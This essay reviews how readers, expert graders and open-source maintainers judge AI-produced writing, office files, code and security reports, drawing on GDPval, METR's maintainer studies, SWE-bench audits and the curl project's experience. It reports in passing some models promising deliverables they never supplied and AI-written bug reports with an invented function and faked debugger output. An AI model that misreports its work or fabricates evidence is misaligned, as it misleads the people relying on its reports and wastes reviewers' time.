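The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The frequent users knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and noticed lists of exactly three items, vaguely optimistic endings and quotations that all sounded alike. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

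Individual readers were less reliable than the group. One of the five took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and recognized only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, as AI-written. The researchers compiled the five readers' clues into a guide and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it. That reader then recognized none of the 30, but the group's majority vote was still right every time.

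Fine-tuning may disguise AI writing better. The detector Pangram did about as well as the five readers on these articles but missed nearly all of the fine-tuned fiction, so experienced readers might miss it too, though Russell and colleagues did not test this.

These results raise a problem for the fiction experiment, because its experts may have recognised many of the prompted excerpts and marked them down for being AI. The experts all taught writing, and some considered themselves good at spotting AI essays. One writer admitted in the interviews that "you want to always be picking the person". Experts' verdicts on quality and fidelity were also more closely correlated for prompted texts (0.64) than for fine-tuned ones (0.39). Chakrabarty and colleagues think this is probably because the experts detected an AI style and lowered both verdicts.

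### What an "AI" label does to ratings

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) changed only the label on a text to test how much believing that a machine wrote it lowers readers' opinion of it. They paired human texts with AI versions of the same content and asked online workers which was better. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw labels that the researchers had secretly swapped.

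| Share choosing the text that a person wrote | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive arguments | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the AI texts and were poor at guessing which ones they were. Correct labels moved about 15 or 16 points of preference to the human text. Swapped labels moved about 17 to 22 points the other way, so the workers were following the word "human" more than anything in the writing. (The abstract mentions a preference of over 30%, but that is the relative increase, from 48.8% to 64.8% for example.)

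The labels probably mattered more here than they would in ordinary reading, because each worker saw "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" side by side and had to pick one. The texts were also short and practical, and none was fiction.

Still, the size of the effect allows a rough estimate of how much recognition could have mattered in the fiction experiment. If the prompted excerpts had been as good as the human ones, but the experts had recognised every one as AI and reacted as these workers did, they would have chosen the AI text about 35% of the time. They actually chose it 27% of the time, so recognition alone could explain around two-thirds of the shortfall from an even split. The true share could be much smaller, since nobody recorded which excerpts the experts recognised, and their written reasons suggest real weaknesses in the prose.

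A tell can therefore lower a rating in two ways, by making the text worse and by revealing that an AI wrote it. Only the first is a fair reason to rate the text lower. Readers could try to avoid the second by deciding what is wrong with a passage before guessing who wrote it, though Zhu and colleagues did not test whether this helps.

Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that US courts might accept training on copyrighted books as fair use, which needs no permission from the author, if the output prominently discloses its AI origin. The proposal assumes that fewer readers would then choose AI books, which they could not test because all their comparisons were blind. The label experiment suggests that disclosure would deter some readers. It also suggests that a publisher would gain from hiding AI authorship, because the workers chose AI texts 68% to 77% of the time when those texts were labeled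 as human-written.

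## Formatting faults in blind tests of professional work

Content and appearance are easier to separate in office work than in fiction, but a judge asked only which of two files is better doesn't have to separate them. GDPval, a test OpenAI published in 2025, relied on such judgments. GPT-5 was among the most accurate models tested, but it lost to human experts mainly because of formatting.

### How the test works

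*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including pharmacist, real estate agent and private detective. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on work they had done. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a slide deck or spreadsheet. The main results come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, which take an expert nearly seven hours on average.

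Other experts in the same occupation graded the results. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained why. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers ran each model three times per task, and three graders compared each result with a human expert's work.

Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, on a measure that gives partial credit for ties. A verdict scores 1 if the model's file is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. For any two graders,

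agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

Two graders who picked winners at random, with no ties, would agree 50% of the time, so 71% agreement is well short of consensus. Averaging over many comparisons evens out individual graders' quirks, but not a preference that most graders share, such as a dislike of messy slides.

### Why the models lost

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, with 47.6% of its files rated as good as or better than the human expert's. It stood out for layout and led on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly, and led on plain text.

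Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' reasons for rejecting the work of four models. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file and never supplied it, or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 had the fewest failures to follow instructions and lost mainly on formatting. Each loss got at most one label, so a file with both messy slides and thin analysis could count under only one of those faults.

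Many of the GPT-5 files that lost in GDPval were still usable. When the researchers showed a sample of them to other experts, about half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar". About 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the new expert thought GPT-5's file was better than the human's. A loss in GDPval therefore often means only that a client would have preferred the other file.

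Claude's lead on layout may partly reflect its tools. The researchers ran Claude through its ordinary user interface so that it could use a new file-creation feature, while the OpenAI models worked with web search and a code tool. The comparison therefore does not show how well each model could lay out a page under the same conditions.

The grading was also only partly blind, because the researchers removed model names from filenames but left the style unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who recognised an AI's work may have marked it down for that reason, as readers did when Zhu and colleagues labelled texts as AI-generated.

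### A prompt that told GPT-5 to look at its work

Many of GPT-5's formatting errors were obvious to anyone who opened the file, so Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt to prevent them. In it, they told the model to convert every document, slide deck and spreadsheet into images, look at each page, and check for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. The model had to fix any fault it found and repeat all the checks. They also banned a special hyphen character that displays badly on some computers and specified which program to use for making PDFs.

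| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which GPT-5 inspected its files visually | 15% | 97% |
| PDFs with black squares in them | over half | none |
| PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors | 86% | 64% |

GPT-5's win rate against the human experts rose by 5 percentage points.

The black squares were almost no evidence of what GPT-5 could do. They probably appeared where a font lacked a character, such as the banned hyphen, and they disappeared without further training. The prompt removed a suspected obstacle, as Firestone recommends. A grader who concluded from the squares that GPT-5 could not produce a clean PDF would have mistaken poor performance for a lack of capability.

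Although GPT-5 was now looking at nearly all of its files, almost two-thirds of its slide decks still had serious faults, so a failure to check its work no longer fully explains them. It must have missed the faults or been unable to fix them, which suggests a weakness in visual layout, though better prompting or tools might have reduced the figure further.

#### What the 5 points measure

The whole gain cannot be credited to appearance, because any of several other changes could have improved the content. The prompt also told GPT-5 to check its files against each instruction, submit as complete a solution as possible and avoid unnecessary words. In addition, the researchers let the model fetch information from the web and had it produce four versions of its work, from which a second copy of GPT-5 picked the best. The paper attributes the 5 points to prompting in one place and mentions prompting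 and these other changes together in another.

Removing the squares may also have made GPT-5 harder to recognise. A grader who had seen several of its PDFs could have learned to associate black squares with AI.

Formatting could have lowered GPT-5's score by more than 5 points, since many of its slides were still bad. To isolate the effect, researchers could repair the appearance of finished files without changing any words or figures, then have new experts grade both versions.

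### GDPval in late 2026

Models have improved so much that their scores in GDPval's comparison with human experts now have little room left to rise. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the human expert 84.9% of the time, against 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stronger models have since come out. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reports that this version still ranks models by blind comparison, so appearance can affect the result.

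These scores do not mean that AI can do most office jobs. GDPval's tasks are self-contained and come with full instructions, whereas employees often have to work out what their employer needs. The research institute Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, and the models had to gather context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

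Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), which introduced a test built from multi-week office projects, found in June that formatting faults were still common among models at every level. The two models with the best presentation viewed their rendered files 21 and 12 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about once in ten tasks. Models that look more often may also be better designers, so this correlation alone does not show that looking helps. The GDPval prompt is stronger evidence because it changed the behaviour of a single model.

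### Scoring each part of the work separately

An overall preference doesn't show how much appearance influenced the judge. Chatbot leaderboards try to correct for style statistically, but tests of professional work can avoid much of the problem by grading the work against a rubric, a list of criteria that are scored separately.

GDPval's public tasks have rubrics too. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) sorts 8,915 of the rubric criteria into five categories and gives the share that a mid-sized model met before and after extra training on office tasks.

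| Category | Share of criteria | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content coverage | 86.6% | 77.4% | 83.4% |
| Numerical claims | 5.9% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| Visual and layout quality | 4.2% | 74.1% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning and argument | 2.2% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| Agreement between sources | 1.2% | 86.4% | 92.2% |

If every criterion counted equally, a file that failed all the visual criteria and met all the others would score about 96%, yet it could lose every blind comparison. The extra training improved visual quality by 13 points, more than it improved any other category, but with equal weighting that would add only about half a point to the total.

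Layout may have a small share because rubric writers find it easier to list required content than to define a good-looking page, so the small share does not prove that clients care little about layout. Rubrics also vary. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) examines a GDPval task that asks for a tool to assess the risk of giving federal grants to applicants. The task's 54-point rubric covers formatting, headings and length as well as topics and citations, but nobody tests whether the tool helps anyone review a grant.

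Scores for different qualities are most useful when testers report each one. Artificial Analysis grades AA-Briefcase for correctness, quality of analysis and presentation, partly to expose work that looks polished but is wrong. A Korean test modelled on GDPval reports seven scores. In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Solar Open 2 comes second overall to a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but beats it on handling data, which a single preference score would have hidden.

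#### Removing the file altogether

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) goes further in separating formatting from content. Professionals wrote 70 requests about large spreadsheets, such as asking which products are ready for sale, and 791 yes-or-no criteria for the answers. An AI judge grades only the text of the reply, so a badly formatted file cannot lower a model's score. Layout counts only where the request specifies it, for example by asking for certain columns.

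A reply passes only if it meets every criterion. The best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of the time, and the median was 19.3%. This is a harsh standard, because the average task has about 11 criteria. If a model met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass

0.92¹¹ ≈ 40%

of tasks. The authors also started from work in which AI models had already failed them, so the scores do not show how often models fail on ordinary spreadsheets.

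When asked for the codes that mark housebound patients in a set of medical forms, GPT-6 Astra gave three correct codes and left out five. In another task, it recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main sheet, but a different sheet showed that only one had clearance. Unlike black squares, neither failure would have been visible to someone reading the answer without the spreadsheet.

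Formatting can still matter a great deal when answers are scored by criteria. Under an all-or-nothing rule, an otherwise perfect answer can fail because it lacks one heading that the rubric requires. The result depends on which criteria the testers make mandatory.

### Whether a client would reject the file too

GDPval's graders would be right to reject work with a formatting fault that makes it unusable, as a client would. A slide deck that will not open has a substantive error, however good the analysis inside it. *DelegateEval* (2026), a proposed test of AI agents with no results yet, applies this principle. Its acceptance checks for a presentation include whether the file opens, whether the client can edit it and whether the key figures have survived. Failing any necessary condition rules out acceptance, while reviewers judge the quality of the layout separately.

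Most faults fall short of this, and a client who finds one can ask for a correction or make it. The cost of the repair therefore matters more than the fact that a grader preferred another file. One of Patwardhan and colleagues' estimates of how much time AI saves ignores this difference. An expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time by hand

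For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, this gives about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, compared with 404 minutes for an expert working alone. In this calculation, the expert starts again after every loss, even if the only fault is a row of black squares. If half of the losing files needed only 30 minutes of repairs, the expected time would fall to about 246 minutes, and the saving would rise from 11% to 39%.

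The half and the 30 minutes are invented figures, and some layouts would take much longer to fix. The estimate also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. That omission matters most for errors a reviewer is likely to miss, such as the five missing patient codes, and much less for faults that are obvious on opening the file.

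## Maintainers reviewing AI code that passes its tests

Substance is easier to separate from appearance in code than in an office document, because anyone can run the code. Programmers do this with tests, short programs that give new code known inputs and check the outputs. But the maintainers of an open-source project have to read, extend and repair a change for years after they merge it, so they also care how it is written and may reject code that passes every test.

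### Working code that was not ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) judged one model by both standards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took 18 issues (requests for a fix or feature) from two large projects in its trial of how AI affects developers' speed. Human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the developers' tests, and its code passed all the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

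METR then manually reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues, asking whether the project could merge it without substantial further work. None was ready to merge, including the four that passed the tests.

| Fault | In 11 changes that failed the tests | In 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few new tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 |
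| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Every change had at least three of these faults. All but the first were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. Formatting and similar errors appeared in 75% of the changes that passed and 73% of those that failed, so noticing one should barely have changed a reader's estimate of whether the code worked. But only four changes passed, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

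METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each test-passing change mergeable, and an average of 42 minutes per change across all 15. The 26 minutes is a third of the 1.3 hours for a whole task, which suggests that Claude had done much of the work. But it is a rough guess about four changes, made by comparing Claude's code with the human version, and it leaves out the time a maintainer would spend finding the faults.

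In two of the changes, the tidiness of the code was a poor guide to whether it worked. In one, Claude wrote a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The code was long-winded, repeated unnecessary checks and ignored a counting function that the project already had. METR marked it down for all of these faults except the long-windedness, but it worked just as the human version did and needed an estimated 15 minutes of repairs. In the other, Claude added support for a Python feature that lets programmers give a data type a new name. The core of the change was two tidy lines with no formatting or quality faults, though the change lacked proper tests and documentation. It also ignored any special rule that a user had set for the new name, so it failed two of the tests. METR estimated that repairs would take 20 minutes.

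Whether missing tests and documentation are cosmetic flaws depends on the project. Anyone can see they are missing, and the program runs without them. But in a project with hundreds of contributors, like these two, the next developer needs them to learn what a function should do and whether a later change has broken it. The same code might be good enough for a small project with one maintainer.

The faults are also uncertain evidence of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do, because METR used a simple set of tools and one general prompt. The prompt didn't mention documentation, so the model may have left it out only because nobody asked for it. However, METR did tell the model to run the project's style checks, and 11 of the 15 changes still had formatting, style-check or type errors.

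### A blind review by maintainers

The reviewers in that study worked for METR and knew that an AI had written the code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI coding. The benchmark consists of 500 past issues from Python projects, and a model solves one if its code passes the tests that came with the original human fix.

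For 95 of these issues, the maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by GPT-5 and four Claude models from 2024 and 2025. They did not know who had written each one, though they may have recognised an AI's style or remembered a human fix. METR also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, so those faults did not count against the models. In its main results, METR counted any pull request that failed the automated tests as rejected.

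#### How often maintainers reject accepted work

METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, to see how consistent such judgments are. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated these changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over final details that maintainers disagree about.

Reviewers who turn down a third of previously accepted work will presumably turn down some good AI work too. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

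adjusted rate = share accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's solutions to 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate is 0.34/0.68 = 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 points lower when maintainers judged their code than when automated tests did. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

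The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise. It assumes maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one, and that they never accept a bad one. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Even at 55%, the gap would still be about 16 points.

The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a strict reviewer could account for much of the difference.

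The 68% figure is still not a fair benchmark for comparing models with people, because human developers usually revise their work after reviewers comment on it, whereas each model had one attempt and no feedback.

### Why the maintainers said no

Maintainers attributed each rejection mainly to poor code quality, damage to other code, or a failure of the core function. The share of changes they accepted barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models. It similarly lost to human experts in GDPval mainly because of formatting.

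Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* missed the first of these improvements because it looked only at acceptance rates. The post showed that a flat line predicted METR's acceptance rates slightly better than a rising one, and concluded that models had not become better programmers for over a year. Five models are too few to establish that, and Opus 4's gains in core logic contradict it.

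Test scores can mislead just as badly in the other direction. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on maintainers' judgments. These estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length, but a forecaster who used only the test-based estimate would expect far more usable work than the model delivered.

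METR says it is not claiming a capability limitation, and thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems. This is plausible, but the researchers did not try it. The result therefore shows how the models performed under one set of conditions, not what they could have done with more elicitation.

#### When a complaint about style concerns a real fault

In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul said that code style comes down to the maintainer's opinion and noted that maintainers rarely rejected a change for breaking other code. Maintainers disagreed even about merged work in the human baseline, which partly supports his view. But some apparent matters of taste have practical consequences.

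*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark by Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output would pass. But if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer's criteria rule this code out.

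The benchmark *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers had raised in code reviews into automated tests. Many AI repairs that passed the ordinary tests failed these, so at least some reviewers' objections are specific enough to check automatically.

Maintainers also overlook faults, so their approval is an imperfect measure of whether code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes by AI agents that were meant to make software faster, and found that nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 merged pull requests from AI agents with 5,044 from people in the same projects, and found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, which would explain some of the difference.

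### Tests that fail correct code

Automated tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or instructions for 59.4% of these tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One task was to make a program read a certain kind of label in Python code. Its tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't request. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for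 three bugs.

The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. A model that failed all of these and solved every other task would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The remaining failures were therefore often not signs of weak programming.

But the scores were also too high because the models' training data had included material from some of the tasks. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to an option that the tests required but the instructions did not, and correctly identified the software version that had introduced it.

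These findings complicate the METR study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked 31 such changes, not chosen at random, and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues. If maintainers would have accepted a tenth of the failed attempts, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 18. The general result would still hold, because OpenAI's audit gives no reason to think that maintainers would have liked the code that passed.

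#### Replacing the benchmark

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so some of its successes are doubtful, as are its failures.

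Adding more tests helps but does not solve the problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes how to strengthen SWE-bench by generating plausible wrong solutions and writing tests to catch them. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) checked 90 AI solutions to issues in the web framework Django, all of which had passed the original tests. The stronger tests had failed 60 of them, but the researchers judged eight of those to be correct. These eight had failed mostly because a test required an unstated detail, such as the wording of a message. The researchers also found three wrong solutions among the 30 that had passed both sets of tests.

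In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that publishers of coding leaderboards should also report the results of such audits and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. Readers could then at least see how much of a model's failure rate comes from the tests.

### Newer models

METR's list of *Notes* up to late November 2026 includes no repeat of the maintainer study, so there is no directly comparable figure for current models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, the benchmark with the warning messages. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote its tasks and grading criteria, which Lu and colleagues divide into blockers and non-blockers. Blockers are criteria that a change must meet for a maintainer to merge it. Code that fails any blocker scores zero, and code that passes them all earns points for meeting the other criteria, such as readability.

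This separates unusable work from merely untidy work, which METR's accept-or-reject decisions could not do. The graders can also use a language model to adapt the tests to a solution, so that a good solution does not fail over something like a function name. But the scores do not measure what share of changes a maintainer would merge, and Cognition competes with some of the companies whose models it ranks.

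In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 53.3% on a revised version of the benchmark. The revision makes the size of the improvement uncertain.

Further training can reduce some of the shortfall. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that additional training raised one existing model, Kimi K3, from 44.2% to 50.0%. The model also improved by 4.5 points on another coding benchmark, so the training may have improved its general programming ability and not just the tidiness of its code.

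The October version of FrontierCode has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the model should fix both.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
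| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |

Grok and Gemini trailed Opus by about 7 points on the earlier version and by 17 to 19 on the later one. The tasks changed in several ways at once, so thoroughness may not be the main cause of the wider gap. If it is, the weaker models' code had looked closer to the best than it was, because a fix that deals with only half of a bug can still be neat.

### Reviewers outside the experiments

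Maintainers in ordinary projects can see who submitted the code and have limited time to review it. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that open pull requests in Apache DataFusion, a database project he helps maintain, grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. He used to review every contributor's work carefully because the effort of writing a pull request was evidence of commitment. A short prompt to an AI agent can now produce one, and a single account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb still sees a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom. Tests written for that code would not reveal either flaw.

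Some maintainers under this pressure appear to judge code by its surface features. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined contributions that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI output. Maintainers gave no explanation for most of them, and the reasons they did give ranged from code that would not build to "looks AI to me". By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience and found that AI authorship alone was not a reason for automatic rejection. Respondents wanted a clear purpose, evidence of checking and a person who would take responsibility for the code. Both findings may be right, since people can be more patient when describing how they review than when they have hundreds of requests waiting.

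Impressions from earlier models also go out of date quickly. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to his project, a library for building terminal programs. The early AI fixes he saw were not worth merging, but he writes that over the past year AI fixes have gone from "flat-out wrong or lazy band-aids" to roughly right.

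## AI-written vulnerability reports to the curl project, 2024 to 2026

Security reports can be harder to check than pull requests, because tests quickly show whether new code runs, while the recipient of a security report first has to work out whether the flaw exists. Daniel Stenberg does this checking as founder and lead developer of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet that has an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars and servers. In May 2025 he was banning people who sent him AI-written junk, but by October 2026 he was defending AI-written reports against people who urged him to ignore them. The reports were still long and recognisably machine-written, but most were now correct.

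### A crash that never happened

From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). Payments ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025, the project had paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025).

In May 2025, someone reported a "novel exploit" in curl's code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main transfer protocol. The report included a demonstration, a description of the test setup and output from a debugger, a program that lets developers see what software was doing when it crashed. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a talk in which Stenberg explained that the function supposedly containing the flaw did not exist in curl and that the debugger session was fake. In his slides for the talk,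 *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), Stenberg writes "Nothing in this report is real" and adds that the crash does not happen.

Stenberg said that he was still inexperienced with such reports and "wasted far too much time" on this one. He had good reason to take it seriously, because getting a debugger log normally meant making the program crash, and faking one took skill. A language model can write a plausible log in seconds. Although Stenberg was an expert, the report's polish led him to take it too seriously at first, and he learned to treat such polish as a warning only with experience.

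His slides list the signs of an AI-written report: excessive politeness, perfect English, title-case headings, em dashes, emoji, too many bullet points and too much text. He told the audience that people who report bugs are usually a little annoyed, and that no human ever opened with an apology. Follow-up questions brought more apologies and long, off-topic replies. The reporter was often just a "copy-and-paste proxy" for a chatbot.

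### When the style was a good warning

Before 2025, more than 15% of submissions turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes that the share fell below 5% in 2025. He estimated that junk AI reports, which he calls "slop", made up about 20% of submissions in July 2025 and 30–70% by February 2026, though he said the exact rate was hard to assess. In May 2025, Stenberg said the team had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help", in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog.

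On these figures, discarding every AI-sounding report in the first half of 2025 would have removed about a fifth of the submissions and no known vulnerability. Although an AI style was strong evidence against a report, the lack of one made a report only slightly more likely to be real. If 5 of every 100 reports were real and the team discarded 20 bad ones, 5 of the remaining 80 would be real, or about 6%.

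The style probably also seemed a more reliable guide than it was. Stenberg could recognise AI help only if the submitter admitted it or the wording revealed it. A careful researcher who found a flaw with AI but described it in their own words would have seemed to be working without it. Curl began asking submitters whether they had used AI, but submitters admitted it in only the first three or four reports.

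The junk took up a lot of time. Three or four members of the seven-person security team looked at each report, for anything from half an hour to three hours each, so one report cost between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. The cost of finding one real vulnerability was

hours per vulnerability = hours per report / share of reports that are real

With 15% of reports real, the team's review time works out to between 10 and 80 hours per real report. With 5% real, it works out to between 30 and 240 hours. Many team members had only a few hours a week for curl.

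Stenberg tried bans, but people could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. Curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 to remove the financial incentive for sending unchecked reports.

### Good findings in the same months

While curl was still receiving junk reports, other people were using AI to find real problems in it. In autumn 2025, security researcher Joshua Rogers sent Stenberg a long list of potential issues from several AI tools. Stenberg called them "truly awesome findings" and soon made 22 fixes. He wrote in the October 17, 2025 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, that the team had worked through 809 potential issues from two AI security tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120.

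In one week that December, curl received six reports through HackerOne, the website where it took submissions, and two were clearly slop. But AI-powered tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities that curl was then preparing to announce, according to the newsletter of December 13. The team confirmed none of the twelve HackerOne submissions it received the following week, while good reports arrived through other channels, including email (*Daniel's week* of December 20, 2025).

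The good tools were often wrong too, since about 85% of the 809 issues led to no fix. But Rogers had presented his list as potential issues for the maintainers to sort through, while bounty hunters tended to label everything critical. Many bounty hunters seem to have believed that a chatbot asked to find a vulnerability would find a real one. Specialised tools also get more out of a model than a single question to a chatbot does, so the two groups differed in how much of the model's capability they drew out as well as in how much care they took.

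The bad reports partly reflected real model limits, since inventing a function and a crash is a substantive error. But anyone who had searched curl's public code for the function would have found that it did not exist. As early as January 2024, Stenberg suspected that even a tiny human check would make such tools far more useful. The bad reports were therefore much better evidence of what careless people would send him than of what AI could find.

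### The same style on accurate reports

Reports became less frequent after the bounty ended, though some slop still arrived (*Daniel's week* of February 12, 2026). Curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so Stenberg could not tell which change had reduced the number of reports. The project went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty, and reports began arriving in large numbers again, but their quality was much better.

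By 22 April 2026, curl was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them were real vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Nearly all the reports involved AI. Of those that were not vulnerabilities, many more than before described real bugs. Reports arrived 20 hours apart on average (*Daniel's week*, 18 April 2026). In May the rate was four to five times that of 2024 (*curl up 2026 summary*).

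A rule that had been safe a year earlier would now have been disastrous:

| Discarding every AI-sounding report | First half of 2025 | From spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports discarded | about 20% | nearly all |
| Real vulnerabilities among those discarded | none known | about 15% |
| Share of all real vulnerabilities missed | none known | nearly all |

By 17 November 2026, Stenberg had counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl that year, as many as the bug bounty had paid for in its first six years.

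In October, Stenberg (2026) responded in *ignore the slop* to people who wanted him to disregard AI-written reports. He says the reports are typically accurate, "even if much too wordy", so he does not call them slop. Ignoring a real vulnerability because of how someone found it would leave curl's users exposed. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI, which was usually obvious from their language and length, so these signs cannot help anyone separate the good reports from the bad.

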